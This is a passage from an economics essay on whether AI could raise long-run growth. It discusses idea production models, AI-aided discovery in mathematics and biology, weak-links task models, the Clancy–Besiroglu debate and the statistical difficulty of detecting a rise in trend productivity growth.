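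There is a good argument that $\theta$ should fall quickly if AI has to examine candidates one at a time. With a million ideas, $\phi = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the term $Z^{\theta}$ is $2^{100}$, and no computer will ever check that many combinations. The argument is weaker if AI can learn general rules. Someone who understands why salt dissolves in water doesn't have to test every salt separately, and each such rule settles a vast number of combinations at once. Physics has provided such rules for centuries while growth stayed steady, so rules alone evidently haven't been enough to cause an explosion. But AI might find them faster, or find them in subjects like biology where people have found few.

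Another problem is that the model requires $\phi$ to be between 0 and 1, but the aggregate American data suggest a value around $-2$. A negative value makes no sense in this model, since it would mean that a researcher has access to less than one idea. Positive values don't fit the historical record either. American research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, so with $\phi = 0.5$ and no duplication, growth should have been approaching 8.6 percent a year.

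Jones's more general formula allows for ideas that get only slightly harder to find but each add less to income. In that case, halving $1-\phi$ would still double growth. If $\phi$ really is $-2$, however, doubling growth requires raising it to $-0.5$, and it is much less clear what kind of search tool would do that. The formula helps show which kinds of improvement last, but the step in $\phi$ from 0.5 to 0.75 is not meant as a forecast, or even as a plausible size for the effect of AI.

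### Somebody still has to run the tests

Someone still has to test a prediction, and the 2019 model has no separate cost for testing. The model in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) includes one. In it, an innovator ranks all the candidates by their predicted chance of success and tests them in that order, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of the test.

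Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate molecules, and each test costs 2 percent of what a working drug would earn. If every molecule has a 1 percent chance of working and the company can't tell them apart, no test is worth running. Now suppose AI picks out 20 molecules that each have a 10 percent chance. Testing these in turn, and stopping when one works, gives an 88 percent chance of finding a drug and takes about nine tests on average. The expected profit is 70 percent of the drug's value. Better prediction has made the project profitable, even though each test costs as much as before.

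But the 980 molecules left over are now less likely to succeed, with a chance of about 0.8 percent each. Agrawal and colleagues think that most current uses of AI in science also search a fixed space, such as molecules, protein sequences or lines of code. (They think their earlier model of combining ideas better suits an AI that approaches human-like general intelligence.) In a fixed space, better ranking mainly makes successes come sooner. It raises growth until the good candidates run out, so lasting growth would require new spaces to search.

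The speed of testing also matters. Testing all 20 molecules at once costs 40 percent of the drug's value, while testing them one at a time and stopping at the first success costs 18 percent on average. But if each test takes six months, testing one at a time takes more than four years on average. Companies with slow tests therefore have good reason to run many at once, despite the extra cost. Faster tests make it more attractive to test one at a time, and the company can then use each result to improve the next prediction.

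Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI may not appear without large investments in testing capacity. They point to "self-driving labs", in which AI proposes an experiment, a robot performs it and the AI learns from the result. In April 2023 the Canadian government gave a self-driving lab project one of the largest federal research grants in the country's history. Such labs could greatly speed up research. But robots and chemicals cost money, so the research budget would still limit the number of tests, as in Weitzman's model.

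### Would AI make research more ambitious?

So far, AI has affected only how many discoveries researchers make, but it might also change which ones they look for. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Combining ideas from nearby fields usually works but improves technology only a little, while combining distant ones is riskier but more valuable. AI helps with both, but proportionally more with distant combinations, so one would expect firms to choose more distant ideas.

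Competition complicates this. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm produces a better product, and AI shortens that period by making rivals faster too. Profits from ambitious discoveries shrink the most, because these discoveries create more opportunities for other firms to build on. If they didn't, firms in the model would always respond to more automation by combining more distant ideas.

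In the main simulation, firms choose increasingly distant combinations until AI performs about 80 percent of research tasks, then start to shift back towards nearby ones. Growth still keeps rising because discoveries come more often. In a second simulation, where a distant discovery helps rivals more and new firms enter research more easily, the shift back begins when AI performs about 25 percent of tasks. Growth peaks when AI performs about 70 percent, and further automation lowers it.

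These percentages come from parameters that Bazzichi and colleagues chose, not from data, so they are not estimates. The model also assumes that each success raises knowledge by some percentage and that doing so never gets harder as knowledge accumulates. More automation can therefore raise growth permanently, as in the fully endogenous models that fit the American record poorly. The useful result is the direction of the effect on bold research, which firms may end up doing less of even if AI makes it easier.

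Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms are more cautious than is best for society, at least when each discovery raises knowledge by less than about 172 percent, which must cover almost every discovery. A firm considers its own profits but not what later inventors will gain from its work. Stronger patents might encourage more ambitious projects by protecting profits for longer, although in practice they can also prevent others from building on a discovery.

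The evidence on how AI affects scientists' choice of topics is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Qianyue Hao and others of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. In it, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. AI probably didn't cause all of the difference in output, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools.

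AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to have had the opposite effect on which topics scientists study. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that, after its second version appeared, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. This makes sense if AI draws people to wherever it has just made work easier. Often that is a subject with plenty of data, but AlphaFold predicted structures that were missing.

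### Mathematics and proteins

Mathematics is the clearest current case of AI-aided discovery, and testing there takes almost no resources. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given one of its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to known conjectures.

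Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result needed $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, each solved problem cost about $1,000 to $11,000, including the failures. A 9 percent success rate is good enough at that price, since a failure wastes only computing time.

Suppose an AI system designed new proteins and also succeeded 9 percent of the time. A proof is finished once the computer has checked it, but someone would have to make each protein and test it in a laboratory. Every failure would therefore waste materials and staff time as well as computing.

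Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) says AI's big gains have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because of this dependence on laboratory work. The model of prioritized search predicts this. When tests are cheap, even mediocre guesses are useful because researchers can test thousands of them. Better guesses can still save a lot of money when tests are expensive, but progress can't go faster than the laboratory work allows.

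*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in the field, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

This burst of results doesn't show that the long-run rate of discovery has risen. The problems that mathematicians had already posed are a limited stock, like the company's 1,000 molecules. Once AI has solved the ones within its reach, the pace will fall unless new problems replace them. In the long run, the pace will depend more on how fast mathematicians and AI systems come up with new problems worth solving. Mathematics may keep supplying them, because a proof often introduces methods that raise further questions,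 but a few months of results aren't enough to tell.

Solving a problem also doesn't automatically raise anyone's income. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. He still expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them, and thinks that people who complain about the lack of applications misunderstand how mathematics helps the rest of science. He is probably right, but the benefits would then arrive after long delays, and many would depend on work in fields where tests are slow and expensive.

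### Do breakthroughs wear themselves out?

If AI tools lose their power as the easy combinations run out, there might be signs of it in the history of research. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for them in 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea counts as established once at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard.

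Lu and colleagues divide the period at AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. New ideas became more common after each breakthrough and then less common again. Each breakthrough also raised the estimated ceiling on the number of ideas in active use, but the actual number later fell below it, by a little after AlexNet and by a lot after the Transformer. There are signs of another downturn since large language models took off in 2022, though Lu and colleagues admit it is too recent to be sure.

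They blame the concentration of research on fewer topics. Inequality in the attention that different topics receive, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, had been flat for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. More than half of the researchers' recorded moves between broad areas of computer science were into AI. If the next breakthrough has to combine ideas that the current one has left out, a field that abandons those ideas makes that breakthrough harder to reach.

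The concentration is well documented, but the exhaustion is less certain. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, since a field can make great progress with its existing vocabulary. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases, but phrases have the same weakness. A larger problem is that Lu and colleagues fit a six-parameter curve separately to each period. The period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly observations, so the curve could fit almost any pattern. The claim that each cycle ends more sharply than the last therefore rests on very little data.

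Structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, offers a partial check. Lu and colleagues find a burst of new ideas followed by a decline there too, first with cryo-electron microscopy, a method for imaging frozen molecules, and then with AlphaFold. AlphaFold's burst was weaker, but the number of ideas in active use grew strongly, apparently because AlphaFold revived research on proteins that scientists had nearly given up on. So AlphaFold, one of the best-known AI tools in science, seems to have helped mostly by making old ideas usable again. That can be very valuable, but the supply of old ideas to revive is limited.

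Even if each breakthrough raises growth only temporarily, growth could stay high as long as new ones kept arriving. AlexNet, the Transformer and the recent language models came about five years apart. If a new breakthrough raised income by 10 percent every five years, annual growth would be 1.9 percentage points higher, nearly enough to take the United States from 2 to 4 percent. Each gain would be a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in income, so growth would fall back as soon as the breakthroughs stopped.

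## What if AI does the research itself?

Tools that assist researchers don't remove the limit set by the number of people who can do research. In the idea production function, that number determines long-run growth, because research effort can't outgrow the population forever. AI that replaced researchers would remove this limit. A country could then buy research effort as it buys equipment, and the extra income from new ideas would help pay for more research.

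### The feedback loop

Suppose machines do all the research, a machine researcher always costs the same, and the country always spends the same share of its income on them. If the population is constant and income is proportional to the stock of ideas $A$, then research effort is proportional to $A$ as well. The idea production function becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda+\phi},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work and $\phi$ is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Dividing by $A$ gives a growth rate of $cA^{\lambda+\phi-1}$. If $\lambda+\phi$ is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is above 1, the result is a "Type II" explosion, and $A$ becomes infinite after $1/[(\lambda+\phi-1)\,g_0]$ years, where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. If it is below 1, growth fades even though machines do all the research.

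The table shows growth in percent a year for an economy that starts at 2 percent, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Year | $\phi = 0.5$ | $\phi = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 75 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 100 | Infinite | 0.4 |

If AI does the research and $\phi = 0.5$, growth doubles in 50 years and doubles again in the next 25. With a constant number of human researchers instead, growth in the same economy would fall to 1.3 percent by year 50. With $\phi = -2$, growth slows even if AI does the research, because one percent more ideas brings only one percent more research, and finding the next one percent at the same pace takes three percent more.

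American data support the right-hand column. When $\phi$ is below 1, $\lambda+\phi$ exceeds 1 exactly when $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ does. The aggregate data put that ratio at about one third, so the condition is not met.

The weakest assumption here is that machine researchers never get cheaper. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer had in the 1970s, a doubling roughly every two years. If a constant budget bought twice as many machine researchers every two years, research effort would grow by about 35 percent a year. Even with $\phi = -2$, economic growth would then approach 12 percent. That would hold only if research consisted entirely of computing, but it also needs laboratories, materials and time, most of which have not become cheaper nearly as fast.

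### Machines in the factory, the laboratory or both

AI could also replace workers who make ordinary goods, and this turns out to matter more for growth than replacing researchers. Trammell and Korinek start with production alone. If machines can do everything that workers do, output is

$$Y = aK + bL,$$

where $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ the number of workers, and $a$ and $b$ their productivity. Machines no longer need people to operate them, so they can build more machines without running short of labour. If the economy saves a share $s$ of its output and a share $d$ of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines eventually grows at a rate of about $sa - d$.

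So growth can continue even if technology doesn't improve. The growth rate depends on how much a machine produces each year relative to its cost. Suppose the economy saves 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. If a machine produces output worth its cost in one year, the economy grows 15 percent a year. If that takes two years, the economy grows 5 percent, and if it takes four, it doesn't grow. If $a$ also keeps rising, growth accelerates.

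This can begin even if robots don't get cheaper, because rising wages can eventually make expensive ones worthwhile. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if capital earns a third of income, firms start to build robots when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can do one person's work. For a robot costing 1 million dollars, that means 500,000 dollars of capital per worker. If the robot costs ten times as much, firms start about 116 years later, assuming capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that very fast growth will probably come eventually, whether or not current data show any sign of it. The argument assumes that machines able to do all the work can be built at some price.

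Trammell and Korinek are less sure how automating research alone would affect growth. It could speed up growth if many machines can work at once without duplicating each other, which means a $\lambda$ close to 1. But growth could stay bounded if other constraints on research remain.

A little arithmetic shows why production makes such a difference. If inputs that nobody can multiply, such as labour and land, earn a constant share $f$ of income, a 1 percent rise in total factor productivity (TFP) eventually raises output, and with it machine research effort, by $1/f$ percent. Since finding the next 1 percent requires $(1-\phi)/\lambda$ percent more research, growth explodes if

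$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > f.$$

The table above left capital out, so labour earned all the income and $f$ was 1. In the actual economy, $f$ is about two thirds, so each 1 percent of TFP brings 1.5 percent more research, only half of the 3 percent needed when $\phi = -2$. If machines took over production too, $f$ would include only natural resources, which earn less than 5 percent of income. Each 1 percent of TFP would then bring more than 20 percent more research, and growth would explode even if ideas kept getting harder to find as quickly as they do in the American data.

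By this calculation, the share $f$ would have to fall below one third, about half of labour's current share of income. The calculation assumes that the share of income going to scarce inputs stays constant as machines become abundant, but that share may change.

### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because rubber seals failed in the cold, though nearly everything else worked. Economists call a task a "weak link" if doing the other tasks better can't make up for doing it badly. Radiology is another example. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans, and the rest of their work becomes more valuable when software reads scans better.

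Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around such tasks. Leaving aside how important each task is, output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set it at 0.3. Any value below 1 makes the exponent inside the brackets negative, so a task that machines do infinitely well adds zero to the sum, and output stays finite.

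If tasks that account for a share $s$ of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 percent if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and by 0.9 percent if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI does half of all work infinitely well. They take this half to cover every task a remote worker could do. It earns a third of GDP, and they put the gain at 18 percent (the formula gives 19). More recently, the Conversable Economist quotes Jones's estimate that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent, which matches the formula if $\sigma$ is 0.2.

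These gains are surprisingly small partly because "nothing else changes" means that people who used to write software or do other remote work don't move into the remaining tasks. If they did move, took their equipment with them and became as productive as the people already there, output would be multiplied again by $1/(1-s)$. The next table shows output in both cases, with current output set to 1.

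| Tasks done infinitely well | $\sigma=0.3$, no one moves | $\sigma=0.3$, everyone moves | $\sigma=0.5$, no one moves | $\sigma=0.5$, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Half of GDP | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 95 percent of GDP | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

If AI automates tasks that make up a third of GDP, the gain rises from 19 percent to nearly 80 percent when the displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. Programmers can't quickly become electricians, so the smaller number is a better guide to the first few years and the larger one to the decades after that. Jones and Tonetti let labour move in their full simulations, but not in their 18 percent figure. That figure is a useful illustration of weak links but a poor estimate of what automating all remote work would eventually be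 worth.

The same formula applies to research. If AI did half of research tasks infinitely well and the researchers all moved to the other half, research effort would rise 2.7-fold. With $\phi = -2$, that would eventually raise income by about 39 percent without permanently raising its growth rate. So as long as some essential research tasks still need people, even very extensive automation works like a powerful tool, and the number of researchers still limits long-run growth.

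To judge how low $\sigma$ is, Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on $\sigma$, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. They also point to computers, whose share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew enormously over that time, but its price fell even faster. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

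### Two simulations

Low substitution didn't prevent past growth, because machines kept taking over tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster. In private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Capital earned 35 percent of income, so this added about 1.3 points a year to TFP growth, while all other sources together subtracted 0.1. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, TFP growth since then would have been 87 percent lower, even with the machines improving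 just as fast.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, new ideas improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and pays for more research. The simulations use the familiar values of 1 for $\lambda$ and −2 for $\phi$, with population growth of 1 percent a year. In one, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in private business. The other uses the rate from the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

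| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, percent a year | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Later growth, percent a year | 2.5 by 2075 | Over 6 by 2030, nearly 10 by 2040 |
| Index of increasing returns | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long-run result | 19 percent a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

The index in the table, $\Phi$, measures how strongly the feedback reinforces itself:

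$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_\ell + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_k\right).$$

A 1 percent increase in ideas makes people $\theta_\ell$ percent better at their tasks and machines $\theta_k$ percent better at theirs. The share of income that eventually goes to capital, $s_K$, is about 0.36. Both simulations set $\theta_\ell$ to 0.5. The index is 0.95 when $\theta_k$ is 4.13, as in private business, and 2.06 when $\theta_k$ is 9.96, as in computers.

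Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, income per person grows in the long run at

$$g = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi},$$

where $n$ is population growth. This gives 19 percent for an index of 0.95, but very small changes in the index would give completely different answers. An index of 0.8 gives 4 percent growth, and 0.99 gives 99 percent. If the population stopped growing, any index below 1 would eventually give no growth at all. The 19 percent is therefore close to meaningless as a forecast, though it does show that a model can have a spectacular long-run rate and still look almost ordinary for generations.

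The slow start is a more robust result. In the private-business simulation, income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also tried one version in which machines eventually do every task and another in which people always keep 3 percent of tasks. Growth explodes in the first and eventually falls to about half a percent a year in the second, but the two paths look the same for the first 75 years.

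The computer simulation starts with growth above 4 percent, which is faster than the American economy is growing. It is best read as showing what would happen if machines everywhere began to improve as fast as computers. Even then, growth takes about 40 years to explode.

All these figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper. Jones's slides from May include newer simulations, in which growth is slightly faster when machines follow past patterns. When machines improve like computers, growth eventually reaches 13 percent, in 2040 according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The revisions have gone in both directions. In January, Jones and Tonetti's baseline ended in explosive growth, and the gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent. In the March version, growth still accelerates slowly, but the baseline no longer ends in an explosion and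 the gain by 2060 is 13 percent.

### Is past automation a good guide?

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that weak links explain much of why economists expect so much less from AI than the people building it do. But one can accept weak links and still expect far faster growth. Bayesian Investor mostly accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but disputes how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

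The simulations extend a trend from data that end between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor argues that AI broke that trend when what it learned on one task began to carry over to others, and that this change is too recent to have affected the data. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of those jobs growth requires, and expects growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Once people are no longer the weak links, poor substitution between human and machine tasks would stop holding growth back, though other limits, such as energy, would remain.

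At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, the share of tasks that people do would take about 170 years to fall from 19 percent to 1 percent. To reach 1 percent by 2030, it would have had to fall by about a third every year from 2023, roughly twenty times the historical rate. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, but these are mostly computer tasks. Extending the trend to robots assumes that ordinary engineering will solve the hardware problems, which is the weakest part of the case.

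The objection to relying on the historical trend is still reasonable. Past machines each did a narrow job, so automating another task usually meant inventing another machine. A system that can learn new tasks by itself would remove much of that work. In *GATE* (2025), a simulation model hosted by the research group Epoch AI, automation accordingly depends on computing power and better algorithms.

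Automation could also slow down as it nears completion. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from the data the economy generates. Even when machines eventually take over every task, the share left to people shrinks ever more slowly. If that share fell by a constant 1.7 percent a year, it would halve every 41 years, but in the model each halving eventually takes longer than the one before. Even with this slowdown, growth in the model explodes once capital can accumulate, while wages stagnate.

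### How much hangs on two numbers

One of the numbers is $\sigma$. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate version of their index that uses only quantities they can measure or assume:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3}.$$

Here $x$ is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is how much people are assumed to improve at their tasks each year, and 3 is the growth of total output, all in percent. With $x$ at 1.7 and $\sigma$ at 0.3, the index is 0.98, slightly higher than the exact 0.95. It reaches 1 when $\sigma$ is 0.32. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the index is 1.3, and growth explodes even if automation only continues at its past pace.

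The evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0.32, so we can't tell from it which side of the line the economy is on. Bayesian Investor reports that the newest version of the model uses 0.2, which by itself would make growth slower.

How easily AI can replace labour may also change as it spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models the fixed cost of training an AI system, which large firms can spread over more work. For computer vision, it projects that automation will reach 23 percent of firms by 2035, and that these firms will employ 60 percent of workers. The elasticity of substitution between AI and labour starts above 1 and later falls below 1. If other kinds of AI follow the same pattern, early growth could be faster than a weak-links model predicts, with the weak links appearing later.

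The other number is $x$, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT, after considering hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry. ChatGPT listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in different years. Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates. In January they called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results.

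The worry is justified, because the historical findings depend heavily on $x$. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. TFP growth from sources other than automation could then be as high as 1.1 percent a year, out of an actual 1.2. Automation might therefore have been responsible for anywhere from almost none to most of American productivity growth.

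The task lists have another problem. Jones and Tonetti asked for tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today, and they treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks. A language model can probably give a reasonable account of when factories began to paint cars by machine, but it is much less clear what a correct answer would be for "management", or how anyone could check it.

### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

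In a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu discussed what would happen to economic growth if AI could do more or less all the mental work that people do. Besiroglu thought growth about ten times faster than normal would be more likely than not. Clancy expected some acceleration but thought growth that fast was unlikely.

Besiroglu's best argument is that explosive growth follows from ordinary economics. Ideas make people and machines more productive, but extra income has not led to extra workers since richer parents began to have fewer children. With AI, extra income could again be turned into extra workers, and building them would take far less than the twenty years it takes to raise a person.

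Clancy replies that the models leave out most of what makes innovation slow. Two centuries of automation haven't raised frontier growth above its trend, because the economy comes to depend on whatever machines still can't do. Much knowledge also comes only from trying things in the world. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and a new kind of power station has to run for years before anyone knows how it ages. Regulators, customers and workers can then all slow the adoption of the results. The Conversable Economist also lists organisational and political change among the possible weak links.

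A supporter of Besiroglu can reply that stronger incentives would shorten the delays. If a faster trial were worth trillions of dollars, companies would run thousands of experiments at once, and countries with lighter rules would attract the investment. This argument is persuasive for delays caused by scarce money or cautious regulators, but much less so for delays caused by biology.

Past automation is also weaker evidence for Clancy than it first appears, because machines took over only some tasks, and Besiroglu's argument is about machines that can do nearly all of them. But reaching that point could take a long time, and Clancy's objections about testing and adoption apply even after AI can do all the thinking.

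Growth could double even if Besiroglu is wrong about explosive growth. Suppose Clancy is right that people remain essential, and over fifty years machines become extremely good at tasks that now make up half of GDP. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 and displaced workers move into other jobs, income would end up 2.7 times as high as otherwise. That would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth for those fifty years, taking it from 2 to 4 percent, but this would still be a level effect. If the displaced workers found nothing useful to do, the same machines would add only 0.6 points a year.

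## How would a doubling of growth show in the data, and is there any sign of one?

Machines that added 2 percentage points a year to growth would show up in the national accounts far sooner than machines that added 0.6. How much sooner depends on how much growth varies from year to year. Suppose it varies around its trend with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 2 points, and that the years are independent of one another. The average of $n$ years then has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$ points. By the usual rule of thumb, an increase of $\Delta$ points stands out once it equals two standard errors, which takes

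$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

years. Four years are enough to tell 4 percent growth from 2 percent, but a rise of half a point takes 64.

Even these numbers are optimistic. If the trend really has risen to 4 percent, a four-year average is as likely to fall below 4 as above it, so the test would miss the change half the time. It takes about twice as long to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

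| Increase in trend growth, points | Years to reach two standard errors | Years for an 80 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

### Why real data are worse

Good and bad years tend to cluster. If the correlation between one year's deviation from trend and the next is 0.4, four years of data contain only a little more information than two independent years, so the test that needed four years of data needs more than eight. Growth has also varied much more in some periods. The margin of error in Jones's comparison of American growth before 1929 and after 1950 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a doubling takes 16 years of data even if the years are independent.

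Recessions distort productivity in particular. In 2020, firms laid off so many less skilled workers that the average skill of those still working rose by 2.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). That raised output per hour without making any individual worker more skilled, and part of the increase reversed the following year.

Statisticians also keep revising the figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth that quarter at an annual rate of 1.5 percent, and the next estimate was 2.2 percent. Quartz (2026) reported that labour productivity growth in the first quarter was revised down from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. Revisions can even change the average over several years, and by more than AI adds to growth in several forecasts. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics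 (2026) raised its figure for productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, largely because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought.

### How economists date a change in trend

James Kahn and Robert Rich developed a method for spotting changes in productivity growth as new data come in. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, explains the method and applies it to recent figures. They assume that productivity growth is always in one of two "regimes", fast or slow, with some chance of switching each quarter. They estimate the growth rates and the dates of the switches from the data rather than choosing them in advance, and find trends of 3.0 percent a year in the fast regime and 1.3 percent in the slow one. Each new quarter of data then raises or lowers the probability that the economy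 is in the fast regime.

Detecting a doubling of growth from productivity figures alone would be very slow. With the same standard deviation of 2 points, a year of 3 percent productivity growth is only about 1.4 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one. Someone who began with a 10 percent probability on the fast regime would need six such years in a row to reach 50 percent.

Kahn and Rich therefore add real wages and consumer spending per hour worked, which should follow the same long-run trend as productivity, and use hours worked to help identify the business cycle. In a 2006 article for the New York Fed, they compare this to how policymakers look for a common signal in many noisy indicators.

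The method has worked fairly well. Productivity growth sped up in 1997, and estimates using only the data available at the time show a clear rise in the probability of fast growth by 1998. By 1999 they almost match the model's estimates made with later data. The slowdown of 2005 took about as long to confirm. Recognizing a change can take much longer without such a tool. Policymakers were slow to notice the slowdown of the early 1970s, and many economists think this delay contributed to that decade's inflation.

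The model has also given false alarms, mostly around recessions. During the pandemic it gave another, indicating faster growth in 2021 but reversing by 2022. In August 2024 it still indicated slow growth, despite very strong productivity figures the year before. Three months later, the probability of fast growth had risen to 41 percent, mainly because a revision to data going back to 2018 added 0.21 points a year to productivity growth and somewhat more to wages and consumption.

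A similar test in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses data to the end of 2025. It gives a 57 percent probability of fast growth based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity (TFP). The same test on data ending in 1997 gave a similarly unclear result, with labour productivity again giving the higher probability. The paper treats this as a reason for cautious optimism, but the reason is weak because the early data from a boom can resemble the data from a false alarm.

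Neither test is designed to detect a doubling. The fast regime in Kahn and Rich's model is 3 percent growth in output per hour, about what the United States had from 1947 to 1972 and again for a decade from the late 1990s. Even a 100 percent probability of being in that regime would mean only that productivity was growing as fast as in the best postwar decades.

### The latest figures

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4 percent (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 25 November 2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months. Growth was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Over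 the latest four quarters, growth averaged a little over 2 percent, and slightly less per person.

Labour productivity looks similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, revised from 3.6 percent. Over the whole year it grew by 2.4 percent, revised from 2.1 percent. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, well above the 1.5 percent of 2007 to 2019 but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

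Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, whether it is high or low. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported a revival, but growth for that quarter was later revised down to 0.3 percent.

The annual figures, which run to 2025, also separate out TFP. They cover private business outside farming.

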